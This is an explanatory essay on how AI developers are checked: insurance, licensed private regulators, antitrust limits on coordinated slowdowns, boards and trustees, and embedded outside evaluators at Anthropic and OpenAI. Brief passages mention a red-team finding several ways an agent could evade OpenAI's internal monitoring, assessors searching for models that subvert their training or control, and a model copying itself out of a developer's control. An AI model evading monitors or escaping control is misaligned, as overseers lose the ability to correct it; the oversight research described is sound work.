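Investors study a developer's risks more closely than most customers do, but they study the risks to their own money. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is considering a release that has a 90% chance of doubling its value and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it and do $1 trillion of damage to other people. On average, the shareholders end up with 0.9 × 200 = $180 billion, a gain of $80 billion. Everyone else can expect to lose 0.1 × 1,000 = $100 billion. Courts could order full compensation after the disaster, but the bankrupt company couldn't pay it. The investors would therefore approve the release even though its expected harm to others exceeds their expected gain.

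Insurance could do better, because an insurer has to consider the claims it may pay. Suppose a firm faces a 2% chance each year of a $10 million claim over something its AI agent does. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is $200,000. If a safeguard costing $60,000 halves the chance of a claim, the premium falls by $100,000 and the firm will buy the safeguard without anyone ordering it to. But if the insurer can't tell that the safeguard works, the premium will stay the same and the firm won't buy it.

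Insurers also need losses that don't all happen at once. If 10,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, an insurer covering all of them can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If the firms all use the same model and a fault in it would affect all of them, the expected payout is still $100 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not one mistake that produced thousands of claims.

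Two startups sell AI insurance that mostly covers businesses against ordinary failures of the tools they use. Armilla, which is backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling a policy in 2025 that pays when an AI tool performs much worse than it did at the start. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, and passing the audit makes the insurance easier to get.

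Other insurers have been removing AI from their general policies. In January 2026 the American firm Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, introduced optional clauses for commercial liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. An exclusion puts some pressure on a business, which must now pay for its own AI accidents, but it also leaves the business with no insurer checking its safeguards.

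The developers themselves have little insurance relative to what they might owe. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. The previous month, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, which involved no deaths and a liability that was fairly easy to calculate. Anthropic has warned investors that no single insurer may be able to cover a catastrophe. This is believable, because the losses would be larger than in the copyright case and much harder to price.

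American legislators have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. The owner of a nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance, and all the owners must contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more. Together these provide around $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about losses beyond that. A shared pool for AI developers would give each a financial interest in its rivals' safety, but it would also leave the public to bear losses above a limit that somebody would have to set.

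### Regulators that compete for clients

The fourth mechanism is an attempt to design a market that serves public aims. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from the two problems that troubled the European standards. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and private bodies that have the skill lack the democratic authority to settle questions of value. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that the scheme would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019. It has four steps:

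1. The government decides what outcomes it wants. These can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. It licenses private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Each must show that its methods achieve the outcomes.
3. It obliges developers to buy the services of a licensed regulator. They can choose which one, and can switch. The regulator sets detailed requirements, checks compliance and can impose fines.
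4. It audits the results, and suspends, restricts or removes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because the government sets the level of safety they must all deliver. Hadfield and Clark hope that the prospect of profit will attract investment and engineers to regulatory technology. For example, a regulator might analyse data from every car in a fleet and detect dangerous driving before anyone crashes. The government would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and the regulators would have a reason to report one another's cheating.

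The scheme could also work across borders without a treaty. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of face-recognition systems. Some audit the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one asks a panel of people to judge whether the system treats groups fairly. A country that distrusts the panel can refuse to license that regulator, and a developer can pick a regulator licensed in the markets it wants to enter. Each country keeps its own aims, and the developer has fewer sets of rules to follow.

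Their example for the most capable models is testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. To get a licence, a company would need tests that justify high confidence that the latest attacks could not make the model useful to terrorists. An expert group would decide what counts as "high confidence" and refine the requirement with experience.

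This is a sensible way to start when nobody knows the right test. But "high confidence" is as vague as "acceptable" was in the AI Act, so a technocratic body would again decide how much risk to tolerate, and the competition would only be over how to test. The government could make that decision itself by setting a maximum risk and leaving experts to judge which methods can show that the risk is below it.

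### What leniency is worth

A developer choosing a regulator has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Suppose a regulator's licence is worth $20 million in future profits, spread equally over ten clients, and one client threatens to leave unless the regulator overlooks a problem. Overlooking it keeps that client's $2 million but puts the $20 million licence at risk. The expected cost exceeds the gain only if the chance of losing the licence is greater than 10%.

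Several things have to happen before a regulator loses its licence. Say there is a 50% chance that government auditors examine the decision, a 50% chance that they recognise it as lenient if they do, and a 30% chance that the government then removes the licence. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5%, which is below the necessary 10%, so a regulator that cares only about money will be lenient. Adding a $20 million fine would double what it stands to lose and reduce the necessary chance to 5%, so the same auditors would then be good enough.

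The number of clients matters even more. With the same licence and fewer equal clients, each client is worth more:

| Clients | Value of keeping one | Chance of losing the licence needed to deter leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 million | More than 10% |
| 4 | $5 million | More than 25% |
| 2 | $10 million | More than 50% |

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a kind of AI. This is a serious problem for the most capable models. If six developers shared three regulators, each regulator would have two clients and would depend heavily on both. The government would also hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence if the other two couldn't take on its work. The scheme therefore seems better suited to hiring software or self-driving cars, which have many suppliers, than to the models whose failure would be worst.

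Disasters can also be too rare to show which regulators are lenient. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of disaster at 0.1% per model per year, while a lenient one allows 0.3%, and each supervises ten models for five years. The strict regulator has about a 5% chance of at least one disaster, and the lenient one about 14%, so even the lenient regulator will most likely have a perfect record. If the government removed a licence after every disaster, leniency would add only nine percentage points to the chance of losing it, less than the 10% needed in the first example. The government can use accident rates to judge a regulator of cars, but for catastrophic risks the auditors have to examine the regulator's tests, which requires much of the expertise that the government was hoping to buy.

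Credit rating agencies before 2008 show what can happen when *p* is close to zero. Banks packaged mortgages into securities, then chose and paid the agency that rated them. If one agency was too strict, a bank could go to another. Many investors, and some official rules, relied on the ratings. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Hadfield and Clark point out that the agencies were shielded from liability for their errors and faced no formal government oversight. Congress did give a federal regulator some power over them in 2006, but barred it from regulating how they arrived at their ratings.

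Hadfield and Clark's scheme has the audits and the removable licence that the agencies' regime lacked, so the comparison doesn't refute the scheme, but it shows how much depends on the fourth step. Hadfield and Clark draw the same lesson from Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation authority had let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification, and its oversight of them was badly underfunded. Under regulatory markets, developers would pay for most of the supervision, but the government would still have to pay for its auditors every year, including years when nothing went wrong.

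### California's bill

The best-known attempt to enact something like this was SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025. It would have let the state's attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers. The bill stalled in the Senate's Appropriations Committee in May 2025. Fathom, a nonprofit that supported it, has since promoted the idea elsewhere, and newer bills call the private bodies independent verification organisations.

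Unlike Hadfield and Clark's design, SB 813 would have made buying certification voluntary. As an incentive, the bill offered certified developers protection against some lawsuits over harm their systems caused.

A voluntary scheme is easier to get through a legislature, and developers would have a reason to join because a certificate could help protect them from expensive lawsuits. But if a regulator is too lenient, that certificate may also defeat the claims of people its client has harmed, who could still go to court under the compulsory scheme. Liability is one of the few ways to make developers pay for harm to outsiders, so a bill that reduces it should require better supervision than one that leaves it alone. Supporters can fairly answer that proving negligence by an AI developer is difficult and slow, and that a working safety check may be worth more to the public than a right to sue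 after a disaster.

### When rivals want to slow down together

All four mechanisms rely on competition, but competition can also prevent developers from being as careful as they would like. Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down for safety or to race ahead. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the first developer, taking account of profit and of its own fear of a disaster:

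| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 8 | 2 |
| Developer races | 10 | 5 |

The developer does better by racing whether the rival slows down (10 instead of 8) or races (5 instead of 2). The rival reasons in the same way, so both race and get 5, although both would prefer the 8 they would get if both slowed down. An enforceable agreement to slow down would solve their problem.

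Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same structure in preparations for AI accidents. Everyone benefits, but the costs fall on whoever slows development or pays for emergency capacity, so each company would prefer that the others do so. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster, and cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much was enough. Similarly, nobody knows how much caution would be enough to avoid an AI catastrophe.

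Antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that a joint slowdown would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

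The plaintiffs also cite a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July. It acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI research. The signatories probably meant to explain why they needed help, but the plaintiffs treat the statement as a sign that the coordination was beginning.

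According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs oppose a private agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that leaving safety to such agreements between powerful companies "could kill us all". The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed its new models in November, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

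Whether there was an agreement at all is a separate question from whether safety could justify one. American law allows rivals to make the same choice separately, and three executives who publicly agree with a competitor's essay have not obviously promised anything. If there was an agreement, a 1978 Supreme Court decision makes a safety defence doubtful. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court held that a defence could not rest on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable.

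There is a good reason for the rule. In the table, the two developers gain from slowing down together, but they would also gain if the danger were imaginary, because they could spend less on research and keep their prices up. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel using safety as an excuse. Even a sincere agreement would let a few companies decide how quickly everyone gets a technology that might cure diseases. But if each company is responsible for itself, as the plaintiffs propose, both developers end up in the cell of the table where they get 5.

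Amodei anticipated the legal problem. The essay asked the US government to mediate safety discussions between the companies, "or at least enable" them, with a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Each may be right about a different kind of work. Companies can share a method for detecting deception in a model without reducing competition much, but if they agree not to release stronger models before a certain date, they restrict what customers can buy.

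The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what the law already permits. Both have precedents. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies announced that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking the law, and in 2015 Congress passed an exemption for such sharing. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than an exemption, and it would probably be enough for sharing test methods. It would not be enough for an agreed slowdown, because private plaintiffs could still sue, and a company that fears the triple damages antitrust law allows will want more protection than guidance offers.

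Mengesha proposes something between a private agreement and a law. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of a developer's control. Each company would file a plan stating what would make it act and what it would then do, and could post a bond that it would lose if it did not follow the plan. Companies would be less afraid of being the only one to act if they knew that their rivals had made similar commitments. Because competitors who share future plans risk violating antitrust law, the plans would have to go through the authority, which could keep out anything about prices or products. The authority could not force a company to file a cautious plan, but it could make incautious plans easier to notice.

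## Who checks those who check

A private regulator that competes for clients needs government auditors to keep it strict. But the auditors have budgets, careers and political masters of their own, so someone should check them as well. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this worry about husbands who set guards over their wives, and asked who would guard the guards. Applied to AI safety, the argument has four premises:

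1. Any body with power over safety decisions may misuse it.
2. Power that someone may misuse needs a check.
3. Only another body with power can provide that check.
4. The checking body must be a new one, which nobody in the chain already checks.

If all four claims are true, every check needs a further check. Nobody can fund endless layers of oversight, so the public must eventually trust someone whom nobody oversees.

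The argument is less alarming if checks only have to be good enough. Suppose a developer's own reviewers, outside evaluators and a regulator each miss 20% of serious problems, and their errors are independent. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the problems get past all three. A fourth such check would cut this to 0.16%, and a society could reasonably decide that it wasn't worth the money. But if the evaluators and the regulator both rely on data the developer chose to give them, they may miss the same problems as its reviewers, and the figure could be as high as 20%. Adding checkers therefore helps much less than making sure that they don't all miss the same problems.

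### Four ways to stop the regress

Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. His Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), addresses Juvenal's question. He accepted that an endless chain of dishonest guardians is logically possible, but thought that real societies often avoid one. They do so in four main ways, each of which denies a different premise.

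| Way out | Premise it denies | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies that check each other | The checker must be a new body | The bodies don't collude |
| Publication | Only a body with power can provide a check | Outsiders can see the evidence, and someone acts on it |
| A final appeal to courts or voters | Power that someone may misuse always needs a further check | The final judges have good reason to judge well |
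| Rules that each party has reason to enforce | Any body with power may misuse it | Breaking the rules costs more than it gains |

Hurwicz imagines three guards in a circle. The first guards a treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Three guards are then enough, if being watched keeps them honest. But they could steal the treasure together. Suppose it is 90 gold coins and honest service earns each guard 10. If they steal the coins and share them equally, each gets 30. A reward of 40 for the first guard to report a theft would make betrayal worth more than a share, and none of them could safely trust the others. In AI, the three might be a company, its evaluator and a government agency, all of which could gain from a successful launch.

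Publishing a risk report lets people without formal power, such as journalists, academics and rival developers, find mistakes and alert a body that can act. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is especially important because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. If an evaluator keeps the evidence private and announces only a verdict, other researchers can't learn from it or develop standards. But competitors and criminals can also read a published report, and publishing it achieves little if none of its readers can impose consequences.

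In Hurwicz's account, voters can be the top guardians. If the police ignore a dangerous person and their supervisors do nothing, citizens can vote out supervisors who hold elective office. Voters have a reason to do this because the police should be protecting them. Voters can misuse their power too, but they will usually suffer for it unless the harm falls on foreigners or on people not yet born. Courts are a different kind of last resort, since judges generally cannot open a case themselves, must give reasons for their decisions, and depend on others to bring them evidence.

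The last option is to make misuse unprofitable. Some economists hold that certain rules need no enforcement because they produce a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. Hurwicz disagreed because such an equilibrium covers only the moves that the rules permit, while people also consider breaking the rules.

Suppose the law lets a developer report an incident briefly or in full. The developer loses 3 units through embarrassment if it reports in full and 5 if it reports briefly, because readers of a brief report suspect the worst. A full report is then the best legal choice. But the developer could also conceal the incident, losing 20 units if someone finds out and nothing otherwise. With a 10% chance of discovery, its average loss from concealment is 2 units, which is less than the loss from a full report. With a 20% chance, the average loss is 4, so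 a full report is the better choice. Hurwicz calls the game that includes illegal moves the "true game", and says that enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them.

Self-interest can even correct corruption that has spread upwards. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation that also advanced their careers. Other guardians, whom Hurwicz calls "intervenors", need no such incentive. They sympathise with the rules and have enough power or respect to make others follow them. He thinks they may be rare but do exist. His evidence is what he calls "casual empiricism", so the lecture establishes that the regress can stop but gives little indication of how often it does. He also gives Prohibition as an example of rules that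 nobody managed to enforce.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board once looked like an unusually strong check on the company. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, most of the directors held no shares in it, and the board's duty was to its mission of benefiting humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

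OpenAI's directors clearly had the formal power to fire Sam Altman, but they could not enforce the decision. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

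The board had also depended on Altman for information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's removal and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The directors who received the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back.

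Another reading is that the staff rescued the company from a rash board that barely explained itself, which would make this an example of guards watching one another. But the employees' check on the board served their own financial interests. A board that wanted to stop a profitable but dangerous release would face the same opposition, even if it explained itself well.

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it first proposed to end its nonprofit's control, but dropped that idea in May after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In the restructuring completed on 28 October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop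 the release of a model.

This gives OpenAI two boards, and the foundation's is meant to oversee the corporation's. At the start, the two had the same members, except that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee, sat only on the foundation's. To remove the corporation's board, the other directors would have had to dismiss themselves. The two attorneys general are a more independent check. They obtained commitments about safety and governance that they can enforce in court, and neither depends on OpenAI's staff or needs its share price to rise. But they are better placed to enforce a promise about who sits on a committee than to judge whether the committee was right about a model.

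### Trustees without shares

Under the terms in Anthropic's securities filing, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no stake in the company but can generally remove most of its directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees can therefore influence who runs the company, though less directly than OpenAI's directors could in 2023.

The trustees' power has limits beyond the founders' majority of the votes on other matters. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and calls this a failsafe. There is a case for having one, because trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and the regress argument applies to them as much as to anyone else.

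The problem with the failsafe is that stockholders hold it, and they have a direct interest in removing a trustee who costs them money. The same document gave the company and some long-standing stockholders the right to enforce the trust's terms, but mentioned no such right for the public, whom the trust exists to benefit. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support, OpenAI's history is a warning, since more than nine in ten employees there sided with the chief executive.

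Electing directors is a fairly easy test of the trust. A harder test would be whether it could remove a director whom the founders, staff and investors all wanted to keep, without losing its powers within a month.

### Evaluators inside the building

Boards and trustees mostly see what managers show them. An outside evaluator, a separate organisation that tests or reviews a developer's models or safety claims, is supposed to examine these directly. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared their role to that of the supervisors whom regulators station inside some banks.

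Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially.

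METR had already been examining Anthropic's research since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

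#### What METR found

Anthropic told the public in its August risk report that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and wrote that exceeding two seemed plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators. The public wording was accurate for that figure, but readers would have learned much more from "about two".

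The difference mattered because stricter rules would begin at a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Nobody outside could have reached that judgement from the public report, so this is good evidence that access can make a difference.

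METR itself estimated that in October Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the rate of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. One benchmark index gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

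METR published these findings on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it might meet the threshold imminently. But the company must have known roughly what METR would publish, since it had to decide what to redact. It is impossible to tell whether Anthropic would have made the same announcement without an outsider involved.

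An earlier review had a clearer effect. METR (2026) assessed the February 2026 risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR reached its conclusion from other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

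#### What readers could not see

METR disclosed in its November findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

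METR's right to describe what was withheld is valuable because it at least lets readers tell a weak argument from a strong one with some of its evidence removed. But Anthropic kept most of what METR saw from the public, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, which is the difficulty Cotra describes.

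Redaction had caused less trouble earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. Apart from the redactions the report noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. That report was about whether AI agents inside the companies might misbehave, whereas the autumn assessment was about how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, which competitors would very much like to know. Publication thus seems to work worst as a check when the information needed to judge a danger is also a trade secret.

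Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the unredacted report, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December and wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

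Byrne's second request avoids most of Anthropic's stated objection, since rivals would not see a document that the committee keeps confidential. Anthropic could still reply that politicians leak, but letting only a few members and a technical adviser read the report in Anthropic's London office would greatly reduce that risk. It could also reply that METR has already read the material on the public's behalf, but Anthropic chose METR itself, whereas the committee's members are elected. If Anthropic still refuses, the committee may have little recourse. Commons committees can formally demand papers, but it is hard to compel a company whose leaders live abroad. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before one and faced little consequence.

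#### OpenAI's assessors

Altman made a similar promise of employee-level access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. Apollo Research looks for signs that models try to subvert their own training or control, and Transluce reviews the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception.

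| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Length | Continuing, according to Amodei's promise | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
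| Who can end it | Anthropic, by withdrawing access | The pilots end unless OpenAI renews them |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased with the choice of assessors, especially as nobody was forcing OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement did not mention the pledge.

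The work still has value despite the restrictions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrow task that people on site could plausibly do in six weeks. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the six-person team says it is allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, and it considers this permission essential. A short, well-targeted investigation can also be useful. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (a kind of training by reward) when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable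 models.

None of these evaluators can order a developer to do anything. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Banks are a poor comparison on this last point, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. SE Gyges is right about authority, but wrote before METR's November reports, which embarrassed Anthropic over its August wording. An evaluator with no power to stop anything can still make a misleading statement more damaging to the company that makes it. It does this best when dismissing the evaluator would seriously hurt the company, which depends on how much investors, officials and the press care.

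### Three researchers and the people they talked to

Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

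The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders have not seen the evidence, so they cannot tell who is right. A company with valuable secrets must be able to discipline people who mishandle them, even if those people work on safety. But whoever is right, dismissing people who may be what Hurwicz calls intervenors makes it riskier for other employees to act as intervenors. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, many will say less, and the evaluator won't know what it missed.

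Clear rules would help honest companies as well as their staff. A developer could list in advance what employees may tell an evaluator, and have someone outside the company hear disputes before dismissing anyone. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain AI employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it does not name outside evaluators, who might understand the report best.

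### How an overseer comes to share the developer's view

Capture occurs when a rule-maker or overseer comes to favour the interests of those it is meant to constrain. It seldom requires a bribe or even a dishonest person. Money is the most obvious route, and the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen is the standard example. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts that Andersen had failed to expose.

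METR avoids the crudest form of this by taking no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model. METR says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. Such support is worth far less to METR than a consulting contract was to Andersen, but free use of expensive models still matters to a research group. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, which partners with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

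Access can influence an evaluator that takes no money. METR's work would be much less interesting without internal data that only the developers have. An evaluator that writes a critical report might not be invited back, and developers can choose among several evaluators. Even governments may have to ask for access. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). METR's reviews are evidence that an evaluator can resist this pressure, but they don't show how many criticisms other evaluators have softened, because a softened criticism leaves no trace.

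Shared careers are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that the accounting profession would consider an auditor conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Public bodies have the same problem. Chi Onwurah, who chairs Britain's science committee, complained in a letter from the House of Commons (2026) that Matt Clifford, chair of the government research agency ARIA, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to keep his public post. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA funds research and does not regulate Anthropic, so this was not regulatory capture. But Clifford had also advised the prime minister on AI, and people who move easily between advising governments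 and representing companies tend to carry assumptions from one role to the other.

Legal authority does not prevent this kind of capture either. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed inside Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues discussing how gently to treat the bank. Goldman had no power to remove its examiners, but the New York Fed dismissed Segarra in 2012. She said this was because she had refused to soften a finding about Goldman. The New York Fed denied it, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

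Developers can influence their own oversight most directly by drafting the rules, because they then have less need to influence the people who enforce them. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

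The rule on blocking models deserves the most attention. A requirement to go to court protects companies from arbitrary officials, and Anthropic had recently seen why that matters in its dealings with the Pentagon. But the government would have to prove its case with evidence that the developer holds. If a company can keep most of the key evidence on its own acceleration from the public and Parliament, an official might find it very hard to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Congress could reduce the problem by giving the government a right to the evidence or, once there were reasonable grounds for concern, by making the developer prove that the model was safe.

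Proposing a bill is ordinary lobbying, and Anthropic has the same right to do it as a trade union does. It becomes regulatory capture if legislators adopt the text because they lack the knowledge or independence to judge it. In this case publication worked as a check, because the leak let critics read the bill before Congress took it up, and the company agreed to change it.

### What only the developers know

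Developers can fairly reply that they know things rule-makers need, and that a law written without them could be useless or harmful. Anthropic told METR when each unreleased model had become available to its staff, which revealed progress that no list of product launches could have shown. Its researchers could also explain which measurements were misleading. An official without such data might base a threshold on public releases, and would then miss what a model did inside the company in the months before release. Excluding developers from the drafting might remove a source of bias, but it would also remove the people most likely to notice that a rule doesn't work.

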